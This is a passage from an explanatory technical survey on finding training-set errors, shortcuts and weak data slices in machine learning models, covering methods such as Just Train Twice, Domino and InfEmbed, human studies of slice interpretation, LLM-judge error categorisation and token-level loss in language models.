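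Knowing what to record is a bigger obstacle than the number of records. A developer who notes the background of 119 birds already suspects the background, and can test that suspicion by comparing error rates. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their method, Just Train Twice, requires users to know about the shortcut and define the groups to match. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) therefore counts it among the methods supervised by group labels, even though its training stages use none. The Waterbirds validation set also shows each kind of bird equally often on land and on water, whereas in practice validation data often have the same shortcut as the training data. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested correction methods under these more realistic conditions and found that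 the validation sets contained too few exceptions to the shortcut for choosing settings reliably.

Nam and colleagues designed Learning from Failure to find the exceptions without an early stop. They train two networks together and deliberately make one of them rely on whatever is easiest. Its loss function multiplies each example's usual effect on the parameters by p^q, where p is the probability the network gives to the label and q is a constant between 0 and 1. With q = 0.7, for example, the multiplier is 0.93 for a picture with p = 0.9 and 0.20 for one with p = 0.1, so the network learns mostly from pictures it already gets right. The other network gives each example the weight

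loss of the biased network / (loss of the biased network + loss of the other network).

Suppose the biased network gives a dog in snow a 0.02 probability of being a dog, and the other network gives it 0.5. The losses are 3.91 and 0.69, and the weight is 0.85. If the networks give a wolf in snow probabilities of 0.99 and 0.8 of being a wolf, the weight is 0.04. On coloured digits with 0.5% exceptions, this weighting raised accuracy on pictures without the association from 35% to 63%. But the method has settings that must be chosen, including q. When Liu and colleagues chose them by average accuracy, the method's worst-group accuracy was 44.1% on Waterbirds and 24.4% on CelebA, lower than that of Just Train Twice.

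### Wrong labels in the error set

A model that has learned a shortcut will usually disagree with wrong labels too. If 1% of the Waterbirds labels were wrong, 48 pictures would be mislabeled, about as many as the waterbirds on land in the error set. Enlarging the error set would then multiply the mislabeled pictures along with the exceptions.

Ahn and Yun (2022), in *Denoising after Entropy-based Debiasing*, randomly changed labels and found that both Just Train Twice and Learning from Failure became worse than ordinary training as the share of wrong labels grew. The effect depends on the data and the method. *Look Beyond Bias with Entropic Adversarial Data Augmentation* (2023) reports a test on coloured digits with 1% random labels, in which Just Train Twice still reached 99.3% accuracy, but Learning from Failure collapsed during training and reached only 63.9%.

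Ahn and Yun tried several methods for removing wrong labels beforehand, including the area under the margin. These removed nearly all of the wrong labels but also many of the exceptions, because both are hard to learn. Ahn and Yun therefore rank pictures without using the given label. They train a biased network mainly on examples it learns easily, then look for pictures whose class it predicts with little confidence. A wolf in snow mislabelled "dog" still looks like an ordinary wolf, so the network should be confident about it. A dog in snow has features of both classes, so the network should be less confident. This can work only if the network has learned something about the animals, since a network that relied only on snow would be equally confident about both pictures.

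Chen, Kruengkrai and Yamagishi (2022), in *Outlier-Aware Training for Improving Group Accuracy Disparities*, looked for wrong labels among outliers, which are examples whose internal representation lies far from the average for their label. In FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, they found 24 wrong labels in a random sample of 100 outliers and 1 in a random sample of 100 other examples. In MultiNLI, they found 10 and 4. Leaving the outliers out of the enlarged error set raised accuracy on the worst MultiNLI group from 75.5% to 77.3% but made no clear difference on FEVER. Most of the outliers they inspected had correct labels, so a developer has to check each one by hand.

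### Finding exceptions in a fully trained model

More recent methods depend less on when training stops. In *Discovering Environments with XRM*, Pezeshki, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2023) train two networks, each on a random half of the training set, and use each network to predict the labels of the half it did not train on. If a network confidently gets one of these examples wrong, the method may replace the example's label with the wrong answer, and the other network then trains on the new label. With two possible labels, the probability of replacement is 2p − 1, where p is the network's confidence, so a mistake made with 95% confidence replaces the label 90% of the time. Both networks rely increasingly on the shortcut as training continues. At the end, every example that either network gets wrong counts as an exception.

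Pezeshki and colleagues chose the settings by counting the replaced labels, which requires no information about groups. They then used the resulting groups in a training method that focuses on the group with the highest loss. Average worst-group accuracy across the four datasets was 80.4%, almost the same as with human group labels. Without group labels for validation, Just Train Twice reached 58.9%, below the 63.9% for ordinary training.

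They also applied the method to CIFAR-10, which has no recorded shortcuts. The aeroplanes that the networks classified correctly when left out of training were mostly in blue skies, and the deer were mostly on green landscapes. The misclassified ones were less typical. Here the errors did suggest a shortcut, background colour. Nobody had entered it as a group beforehand, but a person still had to look at the pictures to notice it.

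Errors of this kind fall on examples where the easiest feature predicts the wrong label, but that feature is not always a shortcut. Pezeshki and colleagues built two sets of coloured digits with statistically identical training data. In one, the digit's shape was the feature that would still predict the label on new data, and their method raised accuracy from 37% to 71%. In the other, that feature was colour, and the method lowered accuracy from 85% to 57%. Deciding whether the easiest feature is a shortcut therefore requires knowing which feature the task is about.

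Two other methods use a normally trained network to look for exceptions. In one, Kumar blurs each training picture and checks whether the network's answer changes. On Waterbirds, it changed for 169 of the 240 exceptions (about 70%), compared with 7.3% of landbirds on land and 3.5% of waterbirds on water. The Just Train Twice error set contained about 117 of the exceptions. The blur test also flagged 293 other pictures, so only 37% of the pictures it flagged were exceptions. Kumar attributes the result to the network memorising the exceptions individually, which makes its answers for them fragile. Another possible explanation is that blurring hides the bird's details but leaves the background colours, in which case the test might not work for a shortcut that consists of fine detail. Kumar tested only one dataset, with a single training run and one amount of blur.

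In *Let Samples Speak*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) average the network's internal representations of all the training examples with the same label, then look for examples that lie closer to another label's average than to their own. If snow is a strong enough feature, a wolf on bare ground will be closer to the dog average. These examples are in effect the training-set errors of a simple classifier that chooses the label with the nearest average. The method can therefore produce an informative set of errors even when the network itself fits every label.

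Methods for correcting shortcuts still need group labels. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) notes that all the methods it compares use group information to select the final model, including those designed to train without it. In *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026) give more weight to training examples that resemble validation examples with the same label from the rare groups. They don't use the loss to set these weights, because wrong labels raise it too. This works better when some labels are wrong, but somebody must first identify the rare groups in the validation set.

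Several methods also return only numbered clusters, without identifying what the members of each cluster share. *UNMASK* (2026), a method for text classifiers, instead describes the shortcuts it finds as true-or-false expressions that a person can read.

### People looking at two telling mistakes

The experiment with wolves and huskies in *Why Should I Trust You?* tested whether people could recognise a shortcut from a few examples. Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken at least one machine learning course each saw ten pictures with the classifier's answers, eight of which were correct. The classifier mistook a wolf without snow for a husky and a husky in snow for a wolf. The researchers asked the students whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then showed the same pictures with explanations marking the parts that had most influenced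 each answer, and repeated the questions.

| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned snow or the background as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |

Fewer than half of the participants named the snow from the errors alone, and they suggested other patterns as well. The task was easier than reading a real error set because both mistakes were exceptions to the shortcut, neither had a wrong label, and participants could compare them with correct answers. In the Waterbirds error set, fewer than half of the pictures are exceptions. The explanations probably account for most of the improvement, but everyone saw the pictures twice, and some participants might have noticed the snow on the second look anyway. No group looked twice without explanations.

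### Shortcuts without exceptions

The ten pictures were not training examples. The snow rule fits all 20 training pictures, so there were no such mistakes among them to show anyone.

If a shortcut holds for every training example, as when snow always matches the label, there are no exceptions for a model to get wrong. Stopping training early doesn't help, because the model's early errors can't be cases where snow and label disagree. Out-of-fold predictions don't help either, because each copy of the model can learn the snow rule from the other pictures and apply it correctly to the ones left out. A model using the rule would also get a perfect score on ordinary held-out data from the same source.

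In *SpurBreast*, Won et al. (2025) divided a collection of breast MRI scans so that, in both the training and validation data, all the images with a tumour came from patients with one property, such as a particular ethnicity, and all the images without a tumour came from patients with another. A model can score highly on both sets by recognising the property, then do much worse on test images where the property and the diagnosis are unrelated. A developer with only the training and validation images could discover the association by comparing the patients' records. But the model could make no errors on those images whether it had learned to recognise tumours or the property, and the developer could not tell which from an empty error set. Distinguishing the two requires images in which the property and the diagnosis don't always match.

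## Can software find the pattern in a set of errors, and do people read it correctly?

Most methods for finding the exceptions to a shortcut return a set of examples, and a person has to work out what they have in common. Slice discovery tries to automate that step. A slice is a subset of examples that share a describable property, such as wolves without snow, and slice discovery tools look for slices on which a particular model does unusually badly. According to *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022), a useful slice must have a high error rate and be coherent, meaning that someone who knows the subject can recognise what its examples share.

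If a table records the attributes of every example, a program can compute the error rate for each slice of the data that matches a rule, such as "nationality = Peruvian". With columns for the animal and for snow, it would soon reach "wolf and no snow", where the snow model is always wrong. The rule also serves as a description of the slice. But the program can find only slices that the columns can express, and photographs and sound recordings rarely come with such columns. Most of the recent tools are for data of that kind.

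### How Domino works

Domino, the tool that Eyuboglu and colleagues built, first converts each picture into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar pictures. For ordinary photographs it uses CLIP, a network trained on 400 million pictures with accompanying text. CLIP also produces embeddings for text, and a sentence's embedding is close to the embeddings of pictures it describes. Domino shortens long embeddings to 128 numbers.

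It then sorts the pictures into clusters with a mixture model, which treats the data as if 25 hidden sources had produced it. Each source j supplies a share P(j) of the pictures. It has a typical embedding with some spread around it, a probability for each label, and a probability for each answer the model might give. Domino scores how well the sources account for a picture with embedding z, label y and model output ŷ by

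Σⱼ P(j) · P(z | j) · P(y | j)^γ · P(ŷ | j)^γ.

The algorithm computes how likely each picture is to belong to each cluster, then adjusts every cluster to fit its likely members. It repeats these two steps until the scores stop improving.

The exponent γ, which Eyuboglu and colleagues set to 10, keeps the embedding from outweighing the errors. Suppose the answer "dog" has a probability of 0.9 in one cluster and 0.1 in another. With γ = 1, that answer counts 9 to 1 in favour of the first cluster, and the 128 numbers in the embedding can easily outweigh it. With γ = 10, it counts about 3.5 billion to 1. A high γ therefore tends to give clusters that each contain one type of error, though they may be less coherent. With a low γ, the pictures in each cluster are similar, but the model may do no worse on them than usual.

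Most clusters contain mainly correct answers, so Domino ranks them by how far the labels differ from the model's answers, adding up the differences over all labels. For the snow model, some possible clusters would score as follows:

| Cluster | Labelled "wolf" | Model answers "wolf" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolves in snow | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Wolves without snow | 100% | 0% | 2 |
| Dogs in snow | 0% | 100% | 2 |
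| Wolves without snow and dogs in snow, mixed equally | 50% | 50% | 0 |

In the mixed cluster, every answer is wrong, but the score is zero because the two kinds of error cancel out. Domino makes such clusters unlikely by starting each one from a single cell of the confusion matrix, such as wolves that the model labels as dogs.

To describe a cluster, Domino averages its members' embeddings and subtracts the average for the cluster's most common label. For wolves without snow, this removes what wolves have in common and leaves mostly the background. Domino then compares the result with the embeddings of thousands of phrases, such as "a photo of" followed by one of the 10,000 most frequent words on English Wikipedia, and returns the closest. "A photo of grass" might come first. Clusters whose members merely lack something are probably harder to describe, because no phrase on such a list means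 "no snow".

Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino on 1,235 combinations of a dataset, a trained model and a planted slice. They planted slices by making a subgroup rare, by tying the label to another feature, or by corrupting some of the labels. Domino found 36% of the planted slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier tools. On photographs, its first description was the slice's name or a synonym in 35–41% of cases, depending on the type of slice. These results may understate Domino's performance, because a trained model can also have weak spots that nobody planted. But the scoring compares each planted slice with the discovered slice that matches it best, and a developer doesn't know which one that is.

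When the planted slice came from a shortcut, simply sorting the pictures by cell of the confusion matrix sometimes worked better. The snow model is an extreme case, since its cell for wolves misclassified as dogs contains only the 25 wolves without snow. A developer who suspects a shortcut should look at the pictures in each cell before trying anything more elaborate.

### Grouping errors by their source in the training data

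A model can misclassify two similar-looking pictures for different reasons. *Error Discovery By Clustering Influence Embeddings* (Wang, Adebayo and colleagues, 2023) defines a coherent slice of the data as one whose errors are "wrong for the same reason". Its tool, InfEmbed, looks for that reason in the training set using influence functions, which estimate how much removing a training example would change the loss on another example. Two errors belong together if the same training examples pushed the model towards both. A full list of influences would be as long as the training set, so InfEmbed compresses it to about 100 numbers per example and clusters those.

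If only the last layer of the network counts, the similarity between two examples is

(y − p)ᵀ(y′ − p′) × xᵀx′.

Here y has a 1 for the given label and a 0 for every other label, p lists the model's probabilities, and x is the network's internal representation of the example. If the model gives one wolf a 0.1 probability of being a wolf and another wolf 0.2, y − p is (0.9, −0.9) for the first and (0.8, −0.8) for the second, and the first factor for the pair is 1.44. If the model gives a dog a 0.9 probability of being a wolf, y − p is (−0.9, 0.9), and the first factor for the dog and the first wolf is −1.62. The formula therefore separates mistakes in opposite directions, much as Domino's exponent does, but has no setting to choose.

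InfEmbed did better than Domino on Domino's benchmark in eight of the nine combinations of data type and planted cause. The usual measure is precision, which here is the share of a discovered slice's ten most typical members that belong to the planted slice. For photographs with a rare subgroup, InfEmbed's precision was 0.65, compared with 0.40 for Domino.

On ImageNet, it also produced an unexpected slice that mixed vine snakes with analogue clocks. Wang and colleagues looked up the training pictures that had most increased the loss on this slice, and the most influential ones all contained a clock hand. The network had apparently confused clock hands with thin snakes. A tool that clusters pictures by content would probably not have grouped snakes with clocks. But a person still had to notice the clock hands, and the explanation is still an untested guess.

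### Running the tools on training data

Developers usually run slice discovery on held-out data. Eyuboglu and colleagues fitted Domino to a validation set. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023), a study of how people interpret the tools' output, ran the tools only on images that the model had not trained on. A model makes more errors on held-out data, and memorisation doesn't inflate its confidence there, but those examples can't be used for training. Johnson and colleagues set aside 75% of their images as test data and trained on 15%, so that the tools would have plenty to work with. Few developers who want an accurate model could give up that much training data.

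The training set is larger, but the tools don't work well on it as it stands. Dividing the snow model's 50 errors among 25 clusters would give an average of two per cluster, and a model that fits every label has no errors to cluster. Memorisation also causes problems for tools that rely on values computed from the model. PlaneSpot, an alternative to Domino, clusters examples by the network's last layer and its confidence, which is close to 1 for almost everything the network has memorised. InfEmbed's similarities shrink towards zero for the same examples, as other influence estimates do.

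Out-of-fold predictions would solve most of this for Domino. It uses only the embeddings, the labels and the model's answers, and the embeddings come from a separate network, so a developer can supply the out-of-fold answer for each training example and leave the rest of the algorithm unchanged. InfEmbed is harder to adapt because each fold has its own copy of the model, and influences computed in different copies are not directly comparable. A developer could run it on one fold at a time, or on a version of the model saved early in training. In each case, the developer still has to check whether the finished model has the weakness found this way.

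None of these tools can find a problem if the data contain no examples of it. Wang and colleagues name this as a major limitation of InfEmbed.

### Concepts, hypotheses and questions to a person

Domino's descriptions come from a different network than the one that made the errors, so they may fit the pictures without explaining the mistakes. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a concept bottleneck model, which first predicts a list of concepts with human names, such as "medium size" or "lake in the background", and then predicts the label from those concepts alone. Any error must come from a wrong concept or from the step that combines them. CB-SLICE changes the predicted concepts one at a time to see which affect the answer. It clusters the errors by the model's scores for those concepts and describes each cluster by the concepts that most determine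 which errors belong to it.

On four datasets with known weak slices, its precision was between 0.78 and 1.00, compared with 0.41 to 0.86 for Domino on the same models. The method also gave a fuller account of the errors on Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. The model classified about 80% of landbirds on water correctly, so the background alone could not explain its errors on the rest. One slice contained landbirds that the model wrongly predicted to be medium-sized. About 94% of the birds with that label are waterbirds, so size was a second cue for "waterbird" besides the background.

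These results depend on someone having labelled the concepts beforehand. Konforti and colleagues used 112 concepts for the birds and added the background, so the known shortcut was already on the list CB-SLICE selected from. The method also explains only concept bottleneck models, so a developer with an ordinary network would have to train one to use it.

In *GH-ESD*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) reverse the order and start with descriptions, for models that locate objects in pictures. A language model proposes conditions that might cause errors, such as "bicycle partially occluded by a person", drawing on general knowledge and captions of the data. A second model, which can interpret pictures, then rates how well each object fits each condition. GH-ESD keeps a condition if errors become more common as the fit improves. To test it, three researchers defined 21 weak slices by examining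 the errors of several detectors, and annotators spent 1,500 hours marking the members of these and of 21 similar slices for another task. GH-ESD's precision was 0.73, against 0.63 for HiBug2, a tool that tags objects and tries combinations of up to three tags.

The test is easier than a real error set, because Zhang and colleagues replaced the detectors' outputs with the correct ones wherever an error belonged to no defined slice. Used alone, conditions proposed from general knowledge reached a precision of 0.62, while those drawn from the data reached only 0.21. A language model can use general knowledge to propose that hidden bicycles are hard to see, but that knowledge is less likely to suggest that a hospital's scanner predicts a collapsed lung.

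In active slice discovery, a person answers questions during the search. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025) tests this on online comments, some of them toxic. The researchers start with a few examples that a person has marked as belonging to a slice, and train a small classifier to recognise the slice from a language model's internal representations. They then ask the person about the examples on which the classifier is least certain, retrain it, and repeat. For "disagree", a slice based on readers' reactions, the best classifier reached 85.8% accuracy using 250 of 12,504 available labels. Slices based on identity, such as comments that mention women or Christians, generally needed a few hundred labels, but results for some slices based on reactions hardly improved with 1,000.

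The accuracy figure is hard to interpret without knowing how common the slice is. If the slice contained 20% of the comments, a classifier that always predicted "no" would be 80% accurate. People had also defined the slices in advance, so the experiment supports using the method to collect more examples of a pattern that somebody has already noticed. It is weaker evidence that the method can find patterns nobody suspects.

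### Slices that look bad by chance

HiBug2 produced 3,666 candidate slices in the comparison with GH-ESD, and only 36% of them were relevant to any of the slices that the researchers had defined. A search on that scale will turn up bad-looking slices even if there is no pattern at all. Suppose a model gets 10% of its examples wrong, entirely at random, and a program checks 3,666 slices of 100 examples each. A typical slice contains 10 errors, but some will have many more:

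| Errors in a slice of 100 | Probability for one slice | Expected number among 3,666 |
|---|---|---|
| 16 or more | 4.0% | 146 |
| 20 or more | 0.20% | 7.3 |
| 22 or more | 0.031% | 1.1 |
| 25 or more | 0.0013% | 0.05 |

About seven slices will have at least twice the normal error rate. A developer who sees only those seven, each with a plausible description, cannot tell that they arose by chance.

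The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable risk of a false alarm by the number of slices checked. To keep the risk of even one false alarm at 5%, a slice is flagged only if the probability of seeing that many errors by chance is below 0.05 / 3,666, or 0.0014%. That requires at least 25 errors out of 100. The correction keeps false alarms rare but misses many real problems. For example, a slice with a true error rate of 20% has only a 13% chance of reaching that threshold.

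The Benjamini–Hochberg correction instead limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported slices. Suppose 30 of the 3,666 slices have 22 or more errors. Chance alone would produce about 1.1 such slices, which is 4% of 30, so a developer who accepts 5% can report all 30. If only 10 slices had 22 or more errors, chance could account for 11% of them, and the developer would need a higher cut-off. Zhang and colleagues tried one version of GH-ESD with this correction and report that its results remained stable. Their standard version uses the steepest rise in errors found across many overlapping stretches of the data, which makes a false alarm more likely for every condition tested.

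With enough data, it is better to search on one set and test on another. A developer might search the out-of-fold errors, choose the ten most interesting slices and test only those on held-out examples. The Bonferroni limit is then 0.05 / 10, or 0.5%, so a slice of 100 examples must contain at least 19 errors to pass. The slice with a true error rate of 20% now has a 64% chance of passing.

Tools like Domino and InfEmbed need separate data because they use the errors to form the slices. In one experiment, InfEmbed sorted a news classifier's results and returned nine slices with a combined accuracy of 3%. One slice contained 45 articles, all of them business stories that the classifier had labelled as world news. Wang and colleagues suggest that the classifier reacts to the names of countries. The slice's 0% accuracy is not evidence for that, because InfEmbed had grouped the articles partly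 by the classifier's errors. A test would have to compare the error rate on all business stories that name a country, including those the classifier got right, with the error rate on other business stories.

### Do people draw the right conclusion?

Johnson and colleagues ran a test of this kind to see what people concluded from slices. They trained a network to recognise objects in COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, and chose five objects: aeroplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. For each object they took four sets of pictures from Domino, four from PlaneSpot and four drawn at random from the network's errors, for 60 sets in all. Every picture contained the object, so an error meant the network had missed it. They had not altered the network to make particular mistakes.

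The 15 participants were computer science students with some knowledge of machine learning. Each saw 12 sets without knowing which method had produced them, and three people saw each set. For each set, participants first looked at 40 random pictures of the object and then at the top 20 pictures in the set, with the network's errors outlined in red. They described a group on which the network does badly, marked the pictures that matched the description and rated how hard the set was to describe. Together they produced 180 hypotheses.

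The researchers then looked for more pictures that matched each hypothesis. They ranked pictures of the object by how highly CLIP scored their match to the description, inspected up to 80 and kept the first 40 that matched. They excluded 44 hypotheses for which they found fewer than 15 matching pictures, so the results on correctness cover 136. They counted a hypothesis as correct if the network's accuracy was at least 20 percentage points lower on the matching pictures than on a comparison sample of pictures of the same object.

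| Source of the pictures | Correct hypotheses | Pictures that matched the description, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |

Only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant. Participants found the sets from both tools easier to describe than sets of random errors, and their descriptions fitted more of the pictures. But about half of the hypotheses they based on PlaneSpot were wrong.

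A hypothesis that fitted more of the pictures was no more likely to be correct. The correlation between the number of matching pictures and the gap in accuracy was 0.08, indistinguishable from zero. Of the two tools' hypotheses, 60% of those that fitted at least 15 of the 20 pictures were correct, compared with 61% overall.

Johnson and colleagues think that this happens because the tools select errors disproportionately, so a slice can misrepresent the group it seems to stand for. Suppose the network misses the broccoli in 40% of photographs of broccoli on pizza, which is also its rate for broccoli in general. Among 100 such photographs there are 40 misses, so a tool that shows 20 photographs can fill the page with misses. The network will then seem to fail every time on broccoli on pizza, and people who conclude that pizza causes the errors will be wrong. This is the same mistake as looking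 at errors without the examples the network got right, but here the software has chosen the photographs, and the result looks more convincing than a random sample would.

People also disagreed about what they saw. All three viewers gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the 40 sets from the tools, and all three gave different descriptions for 30%. Earlier researchers had often written their own descriptions of slices and assumed that others would see the same thing. A team could make use of the disagreement by collecting several hypotheses about each slice and testing them all.

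The percentages are approximate. With 40 matching pictures and an accuracy of about 70%, chance alone typically moves the measured accuracy by 7 percentage points, and with 15 pictures by 12, so some hypotheses near the 20-point limit must have ended up on the wrong side of it. The measured accuracy also depends on how the pictures are found. The network recognised broccoli in 58% of all broccoli pictures but in 88% of the 100 that CLIP ranked highest, probably because CLIP prefers clear views, so the researchers used CLIP to choose their comparison sample as well. The order of the three methods stayed the same when they changed the 20-point limit, and their main conclusions also held with other ways of finding pictures. The study covers only one network, simple objects and students who were not specialists in the subject of the pictures, and a specialist, such as a radiologist looking at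 X-rays, might do better.

### Failure categories assigned by a language model

When a language model makes an error while writing out its reasoning, a developer can have a second language model read the whole text and assign the error to a category. Researchers increasingly publish the percentage of errors in each category and compare these percentages between models. Beesetty (2026), in *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason*, set out to make the same kind of comparison but ended up examining this method of categorizing errors.

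Beesetty gave 12 language models school mathematics problems in 11 languages. A fixed judge model, Claude Sonnet 5, compared each solution with the correct answer and checked for evidence of several kinds of failure. In "compositional collapse", the model identifies a necessary part of the problem and then drops or misuses it. In "reasoning drift", the early steps are right and a later step introduces an error that spreads. The judge could find evidence for more than one category, so a simple program tested the categories in a fixed order and assigned the first that matched. Compositional collapse came first in that order and was the most common failure in all 12 models.

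However, half of the 1,546 failures had evidence for more than one category, and almost all of these showed both collapse and drift. When Beesetty checked for drift first, the most common category changed in 11 of the 12 models. Across all six orders, the share of failures assigned to collapse ranged from 26.4% to 76.4%, even though the solutions and the judge's findings stayed the same. The spreadsheet used for sorting errors by hand avoids this problem because it lets developers tick several categories per row.

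The judge's findings were themselves doubtful. Native speakers of all 11 languages read 179 of the solutions and said whether each answer was correct and, if not, whether the model had noticed something and then dropped or misused it. Beesetty measured their agreement with the judge by Cohen's kappa,

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance),

which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. On whether the answer was correct, κ was 0.93. On collapse, the people and the judge agreed about 50.7% of the 142 wrong answers, but chance would have produced 45.7%, so κ was only 0.09.

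This low figure was due to the judge or its instructions, since people could apply the category fairly consistently. Beesetty had a second native speaker for each language assess the same 142 answers. With 21 answers that the second group found unclear left out, agreement between the two groups of speakers was κ = 0.66, while neither group's agreement with the judge exceeded 0.10.

Beesetty then gave the same judge model the instructions that the people had received. Its agreement with the second group rose from 0.15 to 0.64, close to the agreement between the two groups of people. The judge's original instructions had defined collapse more widely, given no example, asked it to search every solution for evidence of every category, and told it to assess solutions against the reference answer. The experiment changed all four together, so it doesn't show which mattered. Both groups of people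 had read the same example, which may have led them to the same narrow interpretation and made the category look more reliable than it is.

Beesetty recommends four checks before anyone compares failure categories between models:

- Change the order in which the program tests the categories. If the most common category changes, report how many failures have evidence for each category, which does not depend on the order.
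- Report how many failures fit more than one category.
- Have people label a sample that includes the difficult cases. Beesetty's first results came from six languages in which the models did well, and there the judge and the people assigned collapse at almost the same rate, 62% and 59%. Having two people label each item also helps to separate a vague category from a poor judge.
- If the judge and the people disagree mostly in one direction, find the examples responsible and read them.

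In Beesetty's own data, the judge assigned collapse 1.81 times as often as the native speakers did, and much of the difference came from two versions of a problem about puppies. The English original says that one owner's puppies have spots, but the Bengali and Chinese translations omit this. The reference answer is 89%, but the translated text supports 11%. None of the 12 models gave the reference answer in either language. Of 32 such solutions, the judge attributed 27 to collapse, while the two groups of native speakers attributed only 4 and 8. Without the set of problems that contained these two versions, the ratio fell to 1.17. One native speaker, who did not know about the faulty translation, noted that the model had counted the puppies as having no spots because the text mentioned none.

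## What counts as a training-set error for a language model or an agent?

Each maths problem in Beesetty's study has one correct answer, so a developer can count the errors. Most of the text that language models train on has no single correct continuation. A language model reads a stretch of text and gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The label is the token that comes next in the text. If the text reads "For breakfast I had toast" and the model gives "eggs" a slightly higher probability than "toast", that is a training-set error by the definition used for the wolves and dogs, even though "eggs" is also a reasonable continuation.

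### The loss on a single token

Developers therefore look at the loss on each token. They calculate it as for the wolf pictures, from the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Suppose that "For breakfast I had" continues with "toast" half the time and with "eggs" or "porridge" a quarter of the time each. The best possible model gives exactly those probabilities, and it is still wrong half the time if its most probable token counts as its answer. Its loss is 0.69 on "toast" and 1.39 on each of the other two, an average of 1.04. No model can do better on new text, because the remaining loss comes from variation in what people eat for breakfast.

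A high loss can therefore mean that the text is unpredictable or that the model has something left to learn. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, recorded the losses of several language models on about 10 million tokens of held-out text. Losses close to zero were by far the most common, but tokens with losses of 5–10 bits, to which the model gave probabilities between 1 in 32 and 1 in 1,024, contributed most of the average loss. A developer who reads the highest-loss tokens first will probably find many that nobody could have predicted, such as the surname of a person the text has not mentioned before.

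Developers often train language models on most of the text only once, so the loss on a passage just before the model trains on it is effectively a held-out loss, as long as the passage has no duplicates earlier in the data. This loss serves the same purpose as an out-of-fold prediction but requires no retraining.

### Hard or not yet learned?

Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024), in *Rho-1*, separate the two kinds of high loss with a second model, the reference model, which they train on a smaller collection of good text. The excess loss on a token is the model's loss minus the reference model's loss. Here are some made-up values:

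| Text, with the next token in bold | Model's loss | Reference loss | Excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The letter was signed by Mr **Hargreaves** | 7.0 | 6.8 | 0.2 |
| The angles of a triangle add up to **180** | 4.0 | 0.3 | 3.7 |
| She stood in front **of** | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| 17 × 23 = **391** | 6.5 | 6.3 | 0.2 |

The surname has the highest loss, but the reference model does hardly any better on it. The triangle has the highest excess loss, which shows that a model can learn to predict this token and that the model being tested hasn't. The method's main weakness is that a low excess loss shows only that the reference model did little or no better, even if the token is predictable. The product in the last row is completely predictable, but if neither model can multiply, it has a high loss and a low excess loss, just like the surname.

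Lin and colleagues continued training a 1.1-billion-parameter model on 15 billion tokens of mathematical web pages and tracked its loss on about 320,000 held-out tokens. The loss stayed low for 51% of these tokens, fell noticeably for 26%, rose for 12%, and stayed high for 11%, which they think are mostly unpredictable. The average loss fell smoothly and did not show these differences.

They then trained only on the 60% of tokens with the highest excess loss. Average accuracy on a set of maths tests was 16.5 percentage points higher than after training on every token, so excess loss seems to identify tokens worth learning. But the reference model had trained on selected mathematical text, some of it written by other language models, so a token's high excess loss may partly reflect its resemblance to that text. *ssToken* (2025), a later paper on selecting tokens, credits reference models with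 substantial improvements but calls for more practical and flexible methods.

### Grouping tokens by how a model learns them

Some methods group tokens instead of scoring them one at a time, as excess loss does. Michaud and colleagues proposed that language models learn many separate skills, and looked for them by clustering tokens by their gradients. Two tokens belong together if the same changes to the parameters would reduce the loss on both. One of the 400 clusters contained different numbers that each continued a sequence, so the cluster reflected a skill and not a particular token.

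Michaud and colleagues clustered only 10,000 tokens that the model already predicted correctly, with a loss below 0.1, so the clusters are evidence of what the model can do and contain no errors. The clustering also assigns each token to one skill, although they found that the loss on most tokens improves at several model sizes, which suggests that several skills contribute.

In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) allow that predicting a single token may require several skills. They trained a small model to add three-digit numbers and recorded its loss on each digit of the answer throughout training. Clustering the digits by their loss curves separated them by position, but not by whether they required carrying a 1. In the best cluster, 51% of the digits involved a carry, which is close to chance because nearly half of all tens and hundreds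 digits in random sums do.

They then divided each change in loss among several directions in which the parameters moved. Each direction's part is approximately the slope of the loss in that direction multiplied by the distance moved. When they clustered the curves for these parts, carries made up 97% of one cluster. The model had learned to carry at a recognisable point in training, but other improvements on the same digits had hidden this change. In a model trained on Wikipedia, 22 of the 26 directions they examined had at least one cluster with a simple grammatical description. The larger of the two models had only 40 million parameters, and the method needs many copies of the model saved during training.

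In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) cluster tokens by how the parts of a trained model would respond if a token had slightly more weight in the training data. Using 780,000 tokens and a model with 14 million parameters, they found 510 clusters that people could interpret, such as left brackets in multiple-choice questions. The clusters remained coherent in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters.

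Patel and Shanbhag (2025), in *Data Cartography for Detecting Memorization Hotspots and Guiding Data Interventions*, adapt data maps, which earlier researchers drew for classifiers, to models that generate text. One axis is the average loss on an example early in training. The other is how often that loss goes from below a threshold to above it. They call this second measure a memorisation score, but it counts forgetting events and involves no comparison with models trained without the example.

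In their first test, they hid unique sequences in the training text of a small model. Removing the 5% of examples with the highest scores reduced the success rate of extracting these sequences from 100% to 40%. Their second test provides weaker evidence because they trained GPT-2, an early language model, for only three passes. An example can have at most one forgetting event in three passes, so the score had only two possible values.

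### When a grader takes the place of the label

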